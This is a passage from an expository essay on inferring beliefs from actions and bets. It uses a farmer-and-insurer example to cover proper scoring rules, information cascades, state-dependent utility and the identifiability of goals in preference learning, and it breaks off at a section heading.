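$$\mathbb{E}_p\,S(q,x)=\mathbb{E}_p\,u(a(q),x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_p\,u(a(p),x)=\mathbb{E}_p\,S(p,x),$$

because a(p) is by definition the best action at p. If several actions tie for best, the rule can use any of them.

Conversely, any proper scoring rule can be treated as a decision problem in which each possible report is an action and the best action is to report one's own belief. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) states both directions as a single proposition and describes the equivalence as well known since Savage. An insurer who pays for reports and an insurer who watches the harvest are therefore both observing a choice from a menu of payoffs, although only the first designs the menu, since crop prices and the weather set the payoffs in the second case.

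Statisticians use the construction to grade forecasts by their usefulness. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) starts from a decision about how to allocate resources. A forecast's score is the loss from the allocation that would be best if the forecast were right. The score is automatically proper because it comes from a decision problem.

The farmer's rule is proper but not strictly proper. All reports from 0 to 0.4 earn the same, and so do all reports above 0.4, so the farmer's menu really contains only two reports. The quadratic rule does better because it combines many such decisions with different thresholds. Imagine a plot with threshold θ, where harvesting costs the farmer 2θ if it stays dry and waiting costs 2(1 − θ) if it rains. There is one such plot for every θ between 0 and 1, and the insurer uses the farmer's report r to manage them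 all, harvesting wherever r is above θ. The total cost is then

$$\int_0^r 2\theta\,d\theta=r^2\ \text{ if dry},\qquad \int_r^1 2(1-\theta)\,d\theta=(1-r)^2\ \text{ if it rains},$$

which is the squared error of the report. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) contains this calculation. In 1989, Schervish showed that, subject to technical conditions, every proper rule for an event that either happens or doesn't is a mixture of single-threshold decisions, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) recounts. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. The logarithmic score weights them by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out, grows without bound near 0 and 1.

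The mixture also explains why misreporting p as r under the quadratic rule loses exactly (r − p)² on average. The insurer makes the wrong decision only on plots whose thresholds θ lie between p and r. Each wrong decision loses 2|θ − p| on average, and these losses add up to (r − p)². The farmer's real harvest has all its weight on the threshold of 0.4, so a misreport loses nothing unless p and r are on opposite sides of 0.4.

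### The shape of belief regions

With two states, the expected payoff from each action is a straight line in p, so the beliefs for which that action is best form an interval. Suppose the farmer could also cover the crop overnight, which earns 85 if it stays dry and 45 if it rains. Covering earns 85 − 40p on average.

| Action | Dry | Rain | Best when the probability of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
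| Wait | 100 | 0 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Cover and wait | 85 | 45 | 0.25 to 0.625 |
| Harvest today | 60 | 60 | 0.625 to 1 |

The farmer who believes 0.3 now covers the crop, and the insurer learns that the belief is between 0.25 and 0.625. This range is almost as wide as the range from 0 to 0.4 that the insurer could infer with two options. Adding an option can also hide differences in belief that were visible before. The insurer can now tell a belief of 0.1 from 0.3, but can no longer tell 0.3 from 0.5, because the new option is the best one at both.

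One action reveals even less when there are more than two states. Suppose waiting earns 100 if the night is dry, 50 if it drizzles and 0 if it storms, while harvesting still earns 60. A farmer who gives dry weather a probability of 0.7 and a storm 0.3 expects 70 from waiting. So does a farmer who rules out a storm and gives dry weather 0.4 and drizzle 0.6. Both wait, so the insurer can't tell from that choice whether a farmer is worried about storms.

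In 2009, Lambert and Shoham worked out which patterns of belief regions are possible when there are finitely many actions. Frongillo and Kash give a short proof and extend the result to private information other than probabilities. The regions always form what geometers call a power diagram. In a power diagram, each action a has a point s(a), called its site, and a weight w(a), and a belief p belongs to the action for which

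$$\lVert p-s(a)\rVert^2-w(a)$$

is smallest. If all the weights are equal, each belief belongs to the nearest site. For the proof, expand the square. The term ‖p‖² is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison, and what remains is linear in p, just as an expected payoff is. Conversely, one can turn any list of expected payoffs into sites and weights. For the farmer's original two actions, sites at 0.3 and 0.5 with equal weights put the border at 0.4.

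The borders in a power diagram are flat, and each region is a single piece without holes. If the farmer would wait at each of two beliefs, the farmer would also wait at every belief between them. No set of payoffs could lead the farmer to take the same action when nearly certain of either kind of weather but a different action when unsure. An insurer who pays for answers faces the same limit. Lambert and Shoham treat these problems as multiple-choice questions. If the farmer can answer only yes or no to "Are you sure about tomorrow's weather?", no payment can make honesty the best policy.

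### Narrowing the range with more decisions

Suppose the farmer has a second plot where harvesting today earns 75, and waiting earns 100 or 0 as before. The threshold on this plot is 0.25. A farmer whose belief is 0.3 expects only 70 from waiting, so he harvests the second plot and leaves the first. An insurer who sees both decisions can infer that the farmer's belief lies between 0.25 and the first plot's threshold.

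| First plot (threshold 0.4) | Second plot (threshold 0.25) | The belief is between |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 0 and 0.25 |
| Waits | Harvests | 0.25 and 0.4 |
| Harvests | Harvests | 0.4 and 1 |
| Harvests | Waits | No belief fits |

The last row is a useful check on the assumptions. If the farmer harvested the first plot and left the second, the insurer would know that at least one assumption was wrong. The payoffs might not be what the insurer thought, or the farmer might not be maximising the average payoff. The farmer's belief might also have changed between the two decisions, for example because the barometer fell. Two inequalities narrow down a belief only if the farmer acted on the same belief both times.

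An insurer who chooses the decisions can pin down the belief quickly. If the first decision has a threshold of 0.5 and each later one splits the remaining range in half, seven decisions are enough to reduce it to less than one percentage point. (A farmer who notices that early choices determine later offers may have a reason to choose differently, so elicitors usually ask about all the thresholds and carry out one decision at random.)

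An insurer who can only observe the decisions that happen to arise learns much more slowly. If seven plots had thresholds scattered at random between 0 and 1, watching them all would narrow a belief of 0.3 to a range about 24 percentage points wide on average. Real thresholds may also bunch together, since plots in one valley tend to grow similar crops for the same buyers. If the seven thresholds ran from 0.38 to 0.42, the farmer would wait on every plot, and the insurer would learn only that the belief is at most 0.38. Watching all seven plots instead of one would lower that upper limit by at most four percentage points.

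### When an action reveals nothing

How much an action reveals also depends on which beliefs the insurer thought possible. Suppose the insurer knows that the farmer started the day with a belief of 0.3, and that the barometer would move it to either 0.1 or 0.5. These beliefs lie on opposite sides of 0.4, so the farmer's choice reveals the new belief exactly. But if the farmer started at 0.2, and the barometer could move the belief only to 0.1 or 0.3, the farmer waits in either case, and the insurer learns nothing about the barometer's reading.

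People can bring this about themselves by watching each other. In an information cascade, people have learned enough from earlier people's actions that the same action is best for them whatever their private signals. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, developed the idea independently.

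In a simple example of the model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, growers decide one after another whether to adopt a new seed. The seed is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one, and at its price a grower should adopt it if it is more likely than not to be better. Each grower runs a private trial that gives the right answer two times in three. Growers see what earlier growers chose, but not their trial results. An indifferent grower tosses a coin.

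The first grower follows the trial, so the second can infer its result from the first grower's action. If the first grower adopted and the second also has a good result, the second adopts. If the second has a bad result, the two trials cancel out and the second tosses a coin. Two adoptions in a row therefore have the following probabilities:

$$\text{seed better: } \tfrac23\left(\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac59,\qquad \text{seed worse: } \tfrac13\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac29.$$

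After seeing the first two growers adopt the seed, the third gives it a 5/7 probability of being better before looking at a trial. That probability is high enough to outweigh a bad trial result.

| Grower | Earlier actions | Own trial | Belief that the seed is better | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | Good | 2/3 | Adopts |
| First | None | Bad | 1/3 | Rejects |
| Second | One adoption | Good | 4/5 | Adopts |
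| Second | One adoption | Bad | 1/2 | Tosses a coin |
| Third | Two adoptions | Good | 5/6 | Adopts |
| Third | Two adoptions | Bad | 5/9 | Adopts |

The third grower's belief is either 5/6 or 5/9. Both are on the same side of the threshold, so the third grower adopts either way. The fourth grower therefore learns nothing from the third grower's action, faces the same problem, and adopts too, as does everyone afterwards. An observer who has seen a thousand growers in a row adopt the seed knows no more about it than one who saw only the first two. If the first two growers act differently, their actions cancel out and the third grower is in the same position as the first.

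A cascade begins within the first two growers with probability 7/9, and the chance that none has begun after ten growers is about 1 in 2,000. It settles on the right action with probability 5/7, barely better than the 2/3 that a grower would achieve alone. If the growers could see each other's trial results instead of each other's fields, the evidence would keep accumulating and they would eventually become almost certain of the truth. An outsider who paid the growers for their beliefs with a strictly proper rule could also keep learning, because a grower whose belief is 5/6 would give a different report from one whose belief is 5/9.

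In an example of Banerjee's, 100 people choose between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better, but 99 of them have private evidence for B. If the one person with evidence for A chooses first, the second person's evidence cancels out the first's, so the second person chooses A because of its slight initial advantage, and all 100 end up eating there. Someone who counted customers would wrongly conclude that most of them had evidence for A.

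A cascade rests on little evidence, so a little more can end it. In the seed model, publishing the result of one more trial can be enough to make growers use their own results again, even if that trial is slightly less reliable than theirs. Between 1928 and 1941, farmers in Iowa adopted hybrid corn an average of nine years after first hearing of it. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that these farmers were in a cascade of rejection until better evidence arrived. But we would also expect a long delay if each farmer was waiting to be convinced, so we can't tell from the dates alone which explanation is right.

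### When richer choices help

Giving growers in the seed model more than two options would not necessarily prevent cascades. *On the role of responsiveness in rational herds* (Ali, 2018) shows that even having as many actions as beliefs is not enough, because the best action also has to respond to changes in belief. If it does, people who watch each other eventually learn the truth.

Suppose the farmer can harvest any share f of the crop today and leave the rest. The average payoff is 60f + 100(1 − p)(1 − f), a straight line in f, so the farmer does best by harvesting everything or nothing, except at p = 0.4, where every share gives the same average payoff. Even with all these options, the farmer's choice still tells the insurer only whether p is above or below 0.4. *Eliciting Private Information from Selfish Agents* (Frongillo, 2013) includes a fable in which weather stations paid by the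 linear score soon report almost nothing but 0 and 1, for the same reason.

Now suppose that harvesting a share f today also costs 30f² in overtime. Each additional hectare then costs more than the last, and the best share is

$$f=\frac{100p-40}{60}\quad\text{for } p\ge 0.4,\qquad f=0\quad\text{for } p<0.4.$$

A farmer who harvests half the crop reveals a belief of exactly 0.7, but one who harvests nothing reveals only that the belief is at most 0.4, because the harvest cannot go below zero. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that many continuous choices have an end point like this, such as how much alcohol to drink with dinner.

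Banerjee contrasts two models in which people can choose any number. In one, people try to guess an unknown average, and their loss is proportional to the square of their distance from it. Each guess then reveals what the person knew, and later guesses converge on the truth. In the other, only one number wins a prize and a near miss earns nothing. If an earlier person may have found the winning number, copying that person's choice exactly is better than choosing a number close by, so people with different evidence herd on the same choice. Banerjee adds that practical constraints can have the same effect, since machines, for example, come in only a few sizes.

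Adding a few options to a small set can make a person's choice reveal less. The survey considers people who choose from evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, where the truth is either 0 or 1, and who lose the squared distance from the truth. This is the quadratic scoring rule with reports rounded to the nearest permitted number. Suppose private signals are right seven times in ten. If only 0 and 1 are available, the first person follows the signal, at an average loss of 0.3. If one half is also available, choosing it guarantees a loss of 0.25, so the first person chooses it whatever the signal, and everyone after does the same. With five options, the typical error of the final cascade falls from 0.5 to below 0.2. But if signals are right only 51 times in 100, even 49 options work no better than three, because a belief of 0.51 still rounds to one half. The error shrinks towards zero as the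 number of options grows without limit.

Smith and Sørensen showed in 2000 that, in models of this kind, people eventually learn the truth from each other's actions, even with only two actions to choose from, if private signals can be arbitrarily convincing. Sooner or later, someone will have a signal strong enough to go against the crowd. This learning can be very slow. Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out that no data could distinguish signals that are overwhelming extremely rarely from signals that are never overwhelming.

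An elicitor who can't change the options may still be able to control whether people see each other's choices. Banerjee shows that a large enough group does better on average if the first few people have to choose without seeing what the others chose, since their actions then reflect their own evidence. Some courts get a similar effect from the order of voting. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, and the survey reports that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still use similar orders. Junior judges vote before they can defer to anyone more experienced, so their votes reveal more about what they think of the case.

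## Can beliefs be separated from preferences?

The threshold of 0.4 holds only if a dollar is worth as much to the farmer in wet weather as in dry. Suppose that rain would also spoil the farmer's hay and leave him short of cash, so that every dollar is worth twice as much to him if it rains. Waiting still gains him 40 if the weather stays dry, but the 60 he loses if it rains now counts as 120. He waits when

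$$40(1-p)\ge 120p,\qquad\text{that is, when } p\le 0.25.$$

If the farmer believes the chance of rain is 0.3, he harvests today. An insurer who sees the empty field and assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the farmer will conclude that he believes the chance is above 0.4.

Economists call utility state-dependent when the same money is worth more in one state than in another. If a farmer values money more when it rains, an insurer watching the farmer's bets may wrongly conclude that the farmer thinks rain is more likely. The insurer could not correct this mistake even by offering every possible bet on the weather and seeing every choice, because a farmer who does think rain is more likely, and values money equally in any weather, could make all the same choices.

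### Reading beliefs off bets

De Finetti's method of inferring a belief from the price of a ticket works only for people who care only about their average earnings. Ramsey wanted to allow for people who value money in other ways, so he looked for an event to which the agent assigns a probability of one half. He required the event to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the agent doesn't care about the event for its own sake. If the agent also doesn't mind which of two prizes comes if the event happens and which comes if it doesn't, the agent must think the event is as likely as not. An observer can then use the event to measure how much the agent values other things. For example, someone who is indifferent between 40 for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing values 40 halfway between nothing and 100. Once the observer knows these values, they can infer the agent's probabilities for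 other events from its bets on them.

Savage started from comparisons between bets in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). If the farmer would rather win a prize if it rains than win it if a coin lands heads, he thinks rain is more likely than heads. One of Savage's axioms requires that this preference stay the same whatever the prize is. Savage proved that an agent whose choices obey all his axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, and that only one belief fits those choices if each prize has the same utility in every state.

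The axioms exclude some kinds of state-dependent utility. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) gives the example of Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Smith thinks the two outcomes equally likely. If she lives, he values x dollars at x, but if she dies, he becomes more cautious and values them at √x. Suppose he can bet either on her death or on an event that has a probability of one tenth and can happen only if she lives. If the prize is $100, he bets on the unlikely event, because that bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and a bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the prize is $9, he bets on her death, because 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. This reversal violates Savage's axiom, so an observer would know that something was wrong.

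But if every sum were worth half as much to Smith after his wife's death, his bets would never reverse. His choices would satisfy every axiom, yet the belief inferred from them using Savage's theorem would not be the one he holds.

### Why no set of bets is enough

Take any bet that pays the farmer x if it rains and y if it stays dry. If his belief is 0.3 and money is worth twice as much to him in the rain, his expected utility is

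$$0.3\cdot 2x+0.7\,y\;=\;0.6x+0.7y\;=\;1.3\left(\tfrac{6}{13}\,x+\tfrac{7}{13}\,y\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the expected utility of a farmer who believes the chance of rain is 6/13, or about 0.46, and values all dollars equally. Multiplying every bet's value by 1.3 doesn't change which bet is best, so the two farmers make the same choice from any set of bets. Many other farmers, with different combinations of beliefs and values, would also make the same choices.

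| Belief in rain | Value of a dollar in the rain, relative to a dry day |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.7 |
| 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.46 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 |

All four farmers in the table make the same choices, and there is another such farmer for every belief strictly between 0 and 1.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short general proof. Let f(s) be what an option pays in state s, let u_s be the agent's utility from money in that state, and let p be a belief that rules out no state. For any other belief q that rules out no state,

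$$\sum_s p(s)\,u_s(f(s))\;=\;\sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u_s(f(s))\right].$$

The two sides are equal for every option, so an agent who believes q and has the utilities in square brackets ranks all options in the same order as the original agent. Choices depend only on probability multiplied by utility, so we can raise one and lower the other in proportion without changing what the agent chooses. In statistical terms, choices do not identify the belief, because even unlimited data on choices would fit more than one belief.

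Ramsey's method can't always separate beliefs from preferences either. Suppose a farmer believes the chance of rain is one third, and money is worth twice as much to him if it rains. He doesn't mind which of two cash prizes he gets if it rains and which he gets if it stays dry, because 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1. An observer who looked only at his choices would conclude that he thinks the chance of rain is one half. Ramsey could reply that rain isn't ethically neutral for this farmer, but Baccelli objects that this assumes the problem away, since the observer can't verify neutrality from choices either.

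A farmer's enjoyment of sunshine doesn't make it harder to infer his beliefs from his choices, because he enjoys it equally whatever he chooses. The problem arises only when the value of an extra dollar differs between states, and differences in wealth that an observer can't see can be enough to cause that. If a farmer's utility is the logarithm of his wealth, the value of a small extra sum is inversely proportional to what he already has. A farmer who will be half as rich if it rains therefore values a small extra sum twice as much in the rain, even if he doesn't care about the weather itself.

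### Scoring rules have the same problem

A proper scoring rule is a menu of bets, one for each report, so the proof applies to it as well. If the insurer offers the quadratic rule to the farmer with a belief of 0.3, he maximises

$$0.3\cdot 2\,[1-(1-r)^2]+0.7\,[1-r^2],$$

which is largest at r = 6/13. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, derives the general formula. The odds that the agent reports are the true odds multiplied by the relative value of money in the two states. Paying in chances to win a prize removes the effect of risk aversion but not this one, because the prize itself is worth twice as much to the farmer if it rains. He still reports 6/13.

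An insurer who knew that money was worth twice as much to the farmer on rainy days could halve all payments for those days, and the farmer would then report 0.3. But the insurer cannot learn this ratio from any set of bets on the weather.

An elicitor who controls another kind of payment can at least learn whether a reported probability is too high or too low. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) considers a Democratic voter who has reported the probability that the Democratic candidate will win an election, under a rule that pays in chances of winning a prize. The elicitor then offers the voter a choice between two coin tosses. In one, heads brings both the prize for the voter and a donation to the candidate's campaign, and tails brings neither. In the other, heads brings only the prize and tails only the donation.

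Both tosses give the voter an even chance of the prize and the campaign an even chance of the donation, so they differ only in whether the two come together. Let the prize be worth w₁ to the voter if the Democrat wins and w₀ otherwise, and suppose the donation would raise the voter's probability of a win from p to p′. The toss that combines the two is then better for the voter by

$$\tfrac12\,(p'-p)(w_1-w_0).$$

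A voter who prefers to receive the prize and the donation together must value the prize more if the Democrat wins, and has therefore overstated the chance of a win. A voter who prefers to keep them apart has understated it. The elicitor needs to know that the donation helps the candidate, but not by how much, and learns only the direction of the error, not its size.

### Does the true belief matter?

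The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971, which Jacques Drèze published with Savage's reply in 1987. Aumann's example of a man whose wife is gravely ill became the standard one. Savage conceded that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Some theorists went further and held that there was no problem to solve. Tsakas (2022) sets out their reasoning in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* before rejecting it. They saw state-independent utility as just a convenient normalisation. The probability that comes with it may not be what the agent believes, but it predicts the agent's choices among bets perfectly. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, likewise accept that choices do not determine the probabilities, and offer an economic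 reason for choosing one of them.

This view is more defensible than it might seem. An insurer who treats the farmer as someone with a belief of 6/13 and equal values will predict every bet correctly, even after the farmer learns something new. Suppose the barometer falls and doubles the odds of rain. The real farmer's belief rises from 0.3 to 6/13, and that of the imaginary farmer the insurer assumes rises from 6/13 to 12/19, but the two still make the same choices.

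The predictions fail if the relative value of money changes. If the farmer insures his hay, a dollar becomes worth the same to him in any weather, so his threshold goes back to 0.4. With a belief of 0.3, he now leaves the crop standing, but the insurer, who thinks his belief is 6/13, expects him to harvest it.

People also want to know an expert's belief so that they can use it. Someone planning an outdoor wedding needs the farmer's 0.3, and 6/13 might make them cancel it unnecessarily. Baccelli imagines a foreigner who asks a local expert which candidate will win an election. The expert is sure that a certain candidate will win, but she considers this such a disaster that no amount of money would matter to her if he won. Her bets would therefore suggest that she expects him to lose. In another version of Mr Smith's case, Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants his professional opinion before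 deciding whether to have the operation.

Researchers who study wishful thinking have the same difficulty. Supporters of rival parties usually give very different probabilities for the same election outcome, even when paid for accuracy. They may believe what they say, or a dollar may be worth more to them if their own side wins. Tsakas points out that someone might plan to move abroad if their side loses, and the money would buy less there. Researchers who ignore this possibility may overestimate how much the two groups' beliefs differ.

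These examples assume that the agent's belief exists apart from the choices it helps to explain. Tsakas makes this assumption explicitly. If a belief is only a parameter in a model of choice, then 0.3 is no truer than 6/13, and it makes no sense to ask which one the farmer really holds. But it is hard to hold this view while also asking experts what they think.

### Manski's case for asking

Manski argues that economists should ask people for their probabilities instead of trying to infer both beliefs and preferences from choices. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and many experimenters took this as evidence that people care about fairness.

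Suppose a proposer and a responder have $12 to share. Some proposers want only to maximise their own average payoff. Others care about both players and maximise the average product of the two payoffs. Proposers also differ in how likely they think the responder is to accept. Manski's formulas give the following offers.

| The proposer's belief about acceptance | Offer from a selfish proposer | Offer from a fair-minded proposer |
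|---|---|---|
| Probability rises from one half at $0 to certainty at $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Probability rises from zero at $0 to certainty at $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Probability rises from zero at $0 to certainty at $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer half, and two of those four are selfish. An experimenter who sees an offer of $6 can't tell whether the proposer made it out of fairness or fear of rejection, but could learn a lot by asking how likely the proposer thought the responder was to accept $3.

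Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, which leaves only their preferences to infer. Manski thinks this is often implausible. Young people who are deciding whether to go to college would have to know how much college raises earnings, which labour economists themselves disagree about. Researchers also differ on how students forecast their income, with one study assuming that they ignore their own ability and another that they take it fully into account. A researcher who wrongly makes the second assumption can conclude that young people don't care how much college pays.

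An unpaid question has an advantage over a scoring rule here, because an insurer who pays the farmer for his report gives him a reason to say 6/13. But an unpaid farmer also has no financial reason to think carefully, or to be honest if he could gain by misleading the insurer. Robert Nau, a decision theorist whom Baccelli quotes, concluded in 2001 that true probabilities make sense only as something people tell us without backing it up.

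### Finding out what money is worth

The other remedies still use only choices, but more kinds of them. In 1961 Drèze proposed studying agents who can influence the state. The contractor from the builder's example can hurry or dawdle, so the builder can learn from the pace of the work which outcome the contractor prefers. Suppose the contractor does neither when the builder pays him 100 for finishing on time and 150 for finishing late. He must then be equally well off in both cases. If he is also indifferent when the builder pays 200 in both cases, an extra 100 for finishing on time is worth as much to him as an extra 50 for finishing late. A dollar is therefore worth twice as much to him if the job is late, and the builder can use this ratio to work out the contractor's belief from ordinary bets.

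Drèze admitted that this method leads to something like a paradox, because an observer can measure a probability precisely only if the agent can influence it. The method also can't measure beliefs about the weather or about facts that are already settled. Drèze and Aldo Rustichini maintained in 2004 that beliefs can't be separated from preferences without such influence. Baccelli disagrees, and argues that agents who do not maximise expected utility are less exposed to the problem.

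In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed adding hypothetical choices in which the agent takes the probabilities as given. The insurer could ask the farmer to imagine that the chance of rain is one half, and to choose between 50 if it rains and 100 if it stays dry. If he is indifferent, money is worth twice as much to him in the rain. Karni and Schmeidler's later version, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), requires preferences among lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize, such as "rain and 50". *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) also recovers utility from the decision-maker's ranking of probability distributions that someone else specifies. Nobody can carry out the farmer's choice when the actual chance of rain is not one half, so the insurer has to trust what he says he would do, and an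 insurer willing to do that might as well ask him for the probability of rain.

Karni (1999) and Jaffray and Karni (1999) proposed making the payments very large. Suppose the farmer's utility depends only on his total wealth and has an upper and a lower limit. He has less money if it rains, but the insurer doesn't know how much less. If the insurer offers him huge gains and losses, his utility ends up close to one of the same two limits in either weather, and what he already owned hardly matters. As the payments grow, his choices come closer to revealing his belief. Tsakas objects that an elicitor would have to spend enormous sums or ask about imaginary ones, and notes that both papers acknowledge this. The method also needs some assumption about how the limits compare between states. If the range between them were twice as wide in the rain, the rescaling in the proof would still work.

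Jaffray and Karni also describe a method that first measures the agent's hidden payments in each state and then elicits the belief. This doesn't help with Mr Smith, because losing his wife would change his utility regardless of how much money he had.

Jay Lu's 2019 method uses many similar decisions that the agent makes after receiving different signals. The farmer's barometer shows why this works. Suppose it moves his belief in rain from 0.3 to 0.1 on half of all mornings and to 0.5 on the other half. Because money is worth twice as much to him in the rain, his bets look like those of someone whose belief moves from 0.46 to either 0.18 or 0.67. But someone who valued all dollars equally and started at 0.46 should expect to move to the lower belief on only 42 per cent of mornings, since the possible new beliefs have to average out to the old one. An insurer who sees bets matching the lower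 belief on half of mornings can rule out that the farmer values all dollars equally, and in this example a ratio of two is the only one that fits.

Lu's approach requires a lot of data and assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and knows how often each signal occurs. Tsakas considers the approach suitable for hiring, loan approvals and medical advice, where similar decisions recur, but not for a single event such as the next presidential election.

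### Asking about a proxy

Tsakas's own solution is to ask the agent about something else, which he calls a proxy, and calculate the belief from the answers. In his example, a man is paralysed by a neurological disease, and an elicitor wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered and they could enjoy it together, so her bets on his recovery would be misleading. But the husband is about to enter a clinical trial, with an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo, and neither of them will know which he receives.

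1. The elicitor asks the wife how likely it is that her husband received the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he remains paralysed. A scoring rule rewards each answer, but the elicitor pays only for the one whose condition comes true. She answers 0.8 and 0.4.
2. Let x be her probability that he recovers during the trial. Her overall probability that he received the drug must be one half, so 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5, which gives x = 0.25.
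3. Multiplying gives her probability for each combination of treatment and outcome.

| | Recovers | Remains paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

4. The placebo does nothing, so her belief about his recovery without the trial is the same as her belief if he received the placebo: 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.10.

The wife has a reason to answer the two questions honestly because each concerns a single outcome. If her husband recovers, a dollar is worth the same to her whether he took the drug or the placebo, so she gains nothing by giving an answer that is too high or too low.

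Her belief can be very different from what her bets suggest. In the same example, which uses invented numbers, she is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. If money were worth the same to her whether or not he recovered, this would imply that she gives him a 90 per cent chance of recovery. Since she actually gives him a 10 per cent chance, it implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

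The method replaces the assumption that the wife has no stake in her husband's recovery with weaker ones. She must not care which treatment he received once she knows the outcome. She must also accept that the chance of each treatment is one half and that the placebo changes nothing. The elicitor can't test these assumptions from her choices, but can check that she thinks the drug makes a difference, because otherwise her two answers would be the same and any value of x would fit.

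If there is no suitable trial, the elicitor can create a proxy. Suppose several doctors have predicted whether the husband will recover. The elicitor puts a green ball into an urn for each prediction of recovery and a red ball for each prediction of paralysis, then adds some meaningless balls, half green and half red. The elicitor draws one ball, shows it to the wife, and tells her what share of the balls of that colour are real predictions. The elicitor then asks her how likely this ball is to be a real prediction if her husband recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. The crop insurer could do the same with weather forecasts.

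Small mistakes in the answers can greatly change the calculated belief. If the wife had said 0.45 instead of 0.4 for the case in which her husband remains paralysed, her calculated belief in his recovery would be about 0.06 instead of 0.10. If she had said 0.35, it would be about 0.13. Many people in the urn experiment by Danz and colleagues misreported even a probability printed on their screen, and probabilities that depend on an imagined outcome are surely harder to report. Tsakas acknowledges such difficulties, including people's trouble with hypothetical reasoning, but leaves them for others to address.

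### What is left for an elicitor who only watches

Hypothetical choices, large payments and proxies all require an elicitor who can ask or pay. Drèze's method could work for an observer if the agent influences the state and the payments happen to vary in the right way. Lu's method could work if the agent makes the same kind of decision many times and the observer can tell how often each signal occurs. Neither method will help an insurer who can observe only one farmer and one harvest.

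That insurer has to bring in outside knowledge of what money is worth to the farmer. Let w be the value of a dollar in the rain relative to a dollar on a dry day. The farmer waits if his belief is at most

$$\frac{40}{40+60w}.$$

If the insurer knows only that w is between 1 and 2, the threshold is between 0.25 and 0.4. A harvest then shows that the farmer's belief is at least 0.25, and a standing crop shows that it is at most 0.4. An insurer who knows nothing about w can't rule out any belief strictly between 0 and 1, whatever the farmer does.

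Changes in belief are easier to recover than the beliefs themselves. The odds implied by the farmer's bets are w times his true odds, so if w stays the same, both change by the same factor. An observer who sees the implied probability rise from 6/13 to 12/19 after the barometer falls knows that the farmer's true odds of rain have doubled, but doesn't know what they were.

### When the agent may not be rational

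So far, we have assumed that the agent chooses whatever is best given its beliefs and preferences. If the insurer doubts this too, the farmer's actions fit even more explanations. A farmer who harvests has a belief of at least 0.4 if he maximises his average payoff and values all dollars equally, but at most 0.4 if he always picks the worse option. If he harvests on the same date every year, he could have any belief.

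Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied how machines might learn what people want by observing them, and proved in 2018 that any behaviour is compatible with many combinations of goals and ways of choosing. For example, someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and gets every decision backwards. They also showed that looking for the simplest combination won't necessarily find the right one, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any. One of these combines perfect rationality with a desire only to do exactly what the person did. To rule such combinations out, an observer has to assume something about people's goals or mistakes that their behaviour doesn't show.

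Rohin Shah and colleagues tested in 2019 whether a machine could learn simulated people's biases instead of assuming them. Their methods still required either knowing the person's goal in some tasks or assuming that the person was close to rational. A rough assumption about rationality may not be good enough. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2024 that a slightly wrong model of how an agent chooses can lead to large errors about what the agent wants.

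The insurer could look for similar help in decisions where the farmer's belief is not in doubt. If everybody knows a storm is coming and the farmer still leaves the crop standing, he gives up 60 and gains nothing under the payoffs the insurer has assumed. Either he has chosen badly or those assumed payoffs are wrong.

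## What can many choices and outcomes show?

An insurer with long enough records can compare what the farmer said and did with what happened afterwards. Suppose the farmer put the chance of rain at 0.3 on each of 100 past days, and it rained on 30 of them. His reports matched the overall frequency of rain exactly, but he harvested on some of those days and waited on others.

| | Rain | Dry | Share of days with rain |
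|---|---|---|---|
| Harvested | 18 | 22 | 45% |
| Waited | 12 | 48 | 20% |

If the farmer had no information beyond the 0.3 chance of rain he reported, it should have rained about equally often on the days he harvested and the days he waited, whatever his reasons for choosing. A gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times, so he seems to have known more than he reported. Perhaps he used the barometer to put the chance of rain at 0.45 on some mornings and 0.2 on others, but gave his usual answer of 0.3 whenever anyone asked. With a threshold of 0.4, he would have harvested on the 0.45 mornings and waited on the 0.2 mornings.

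### Testing reports against actions

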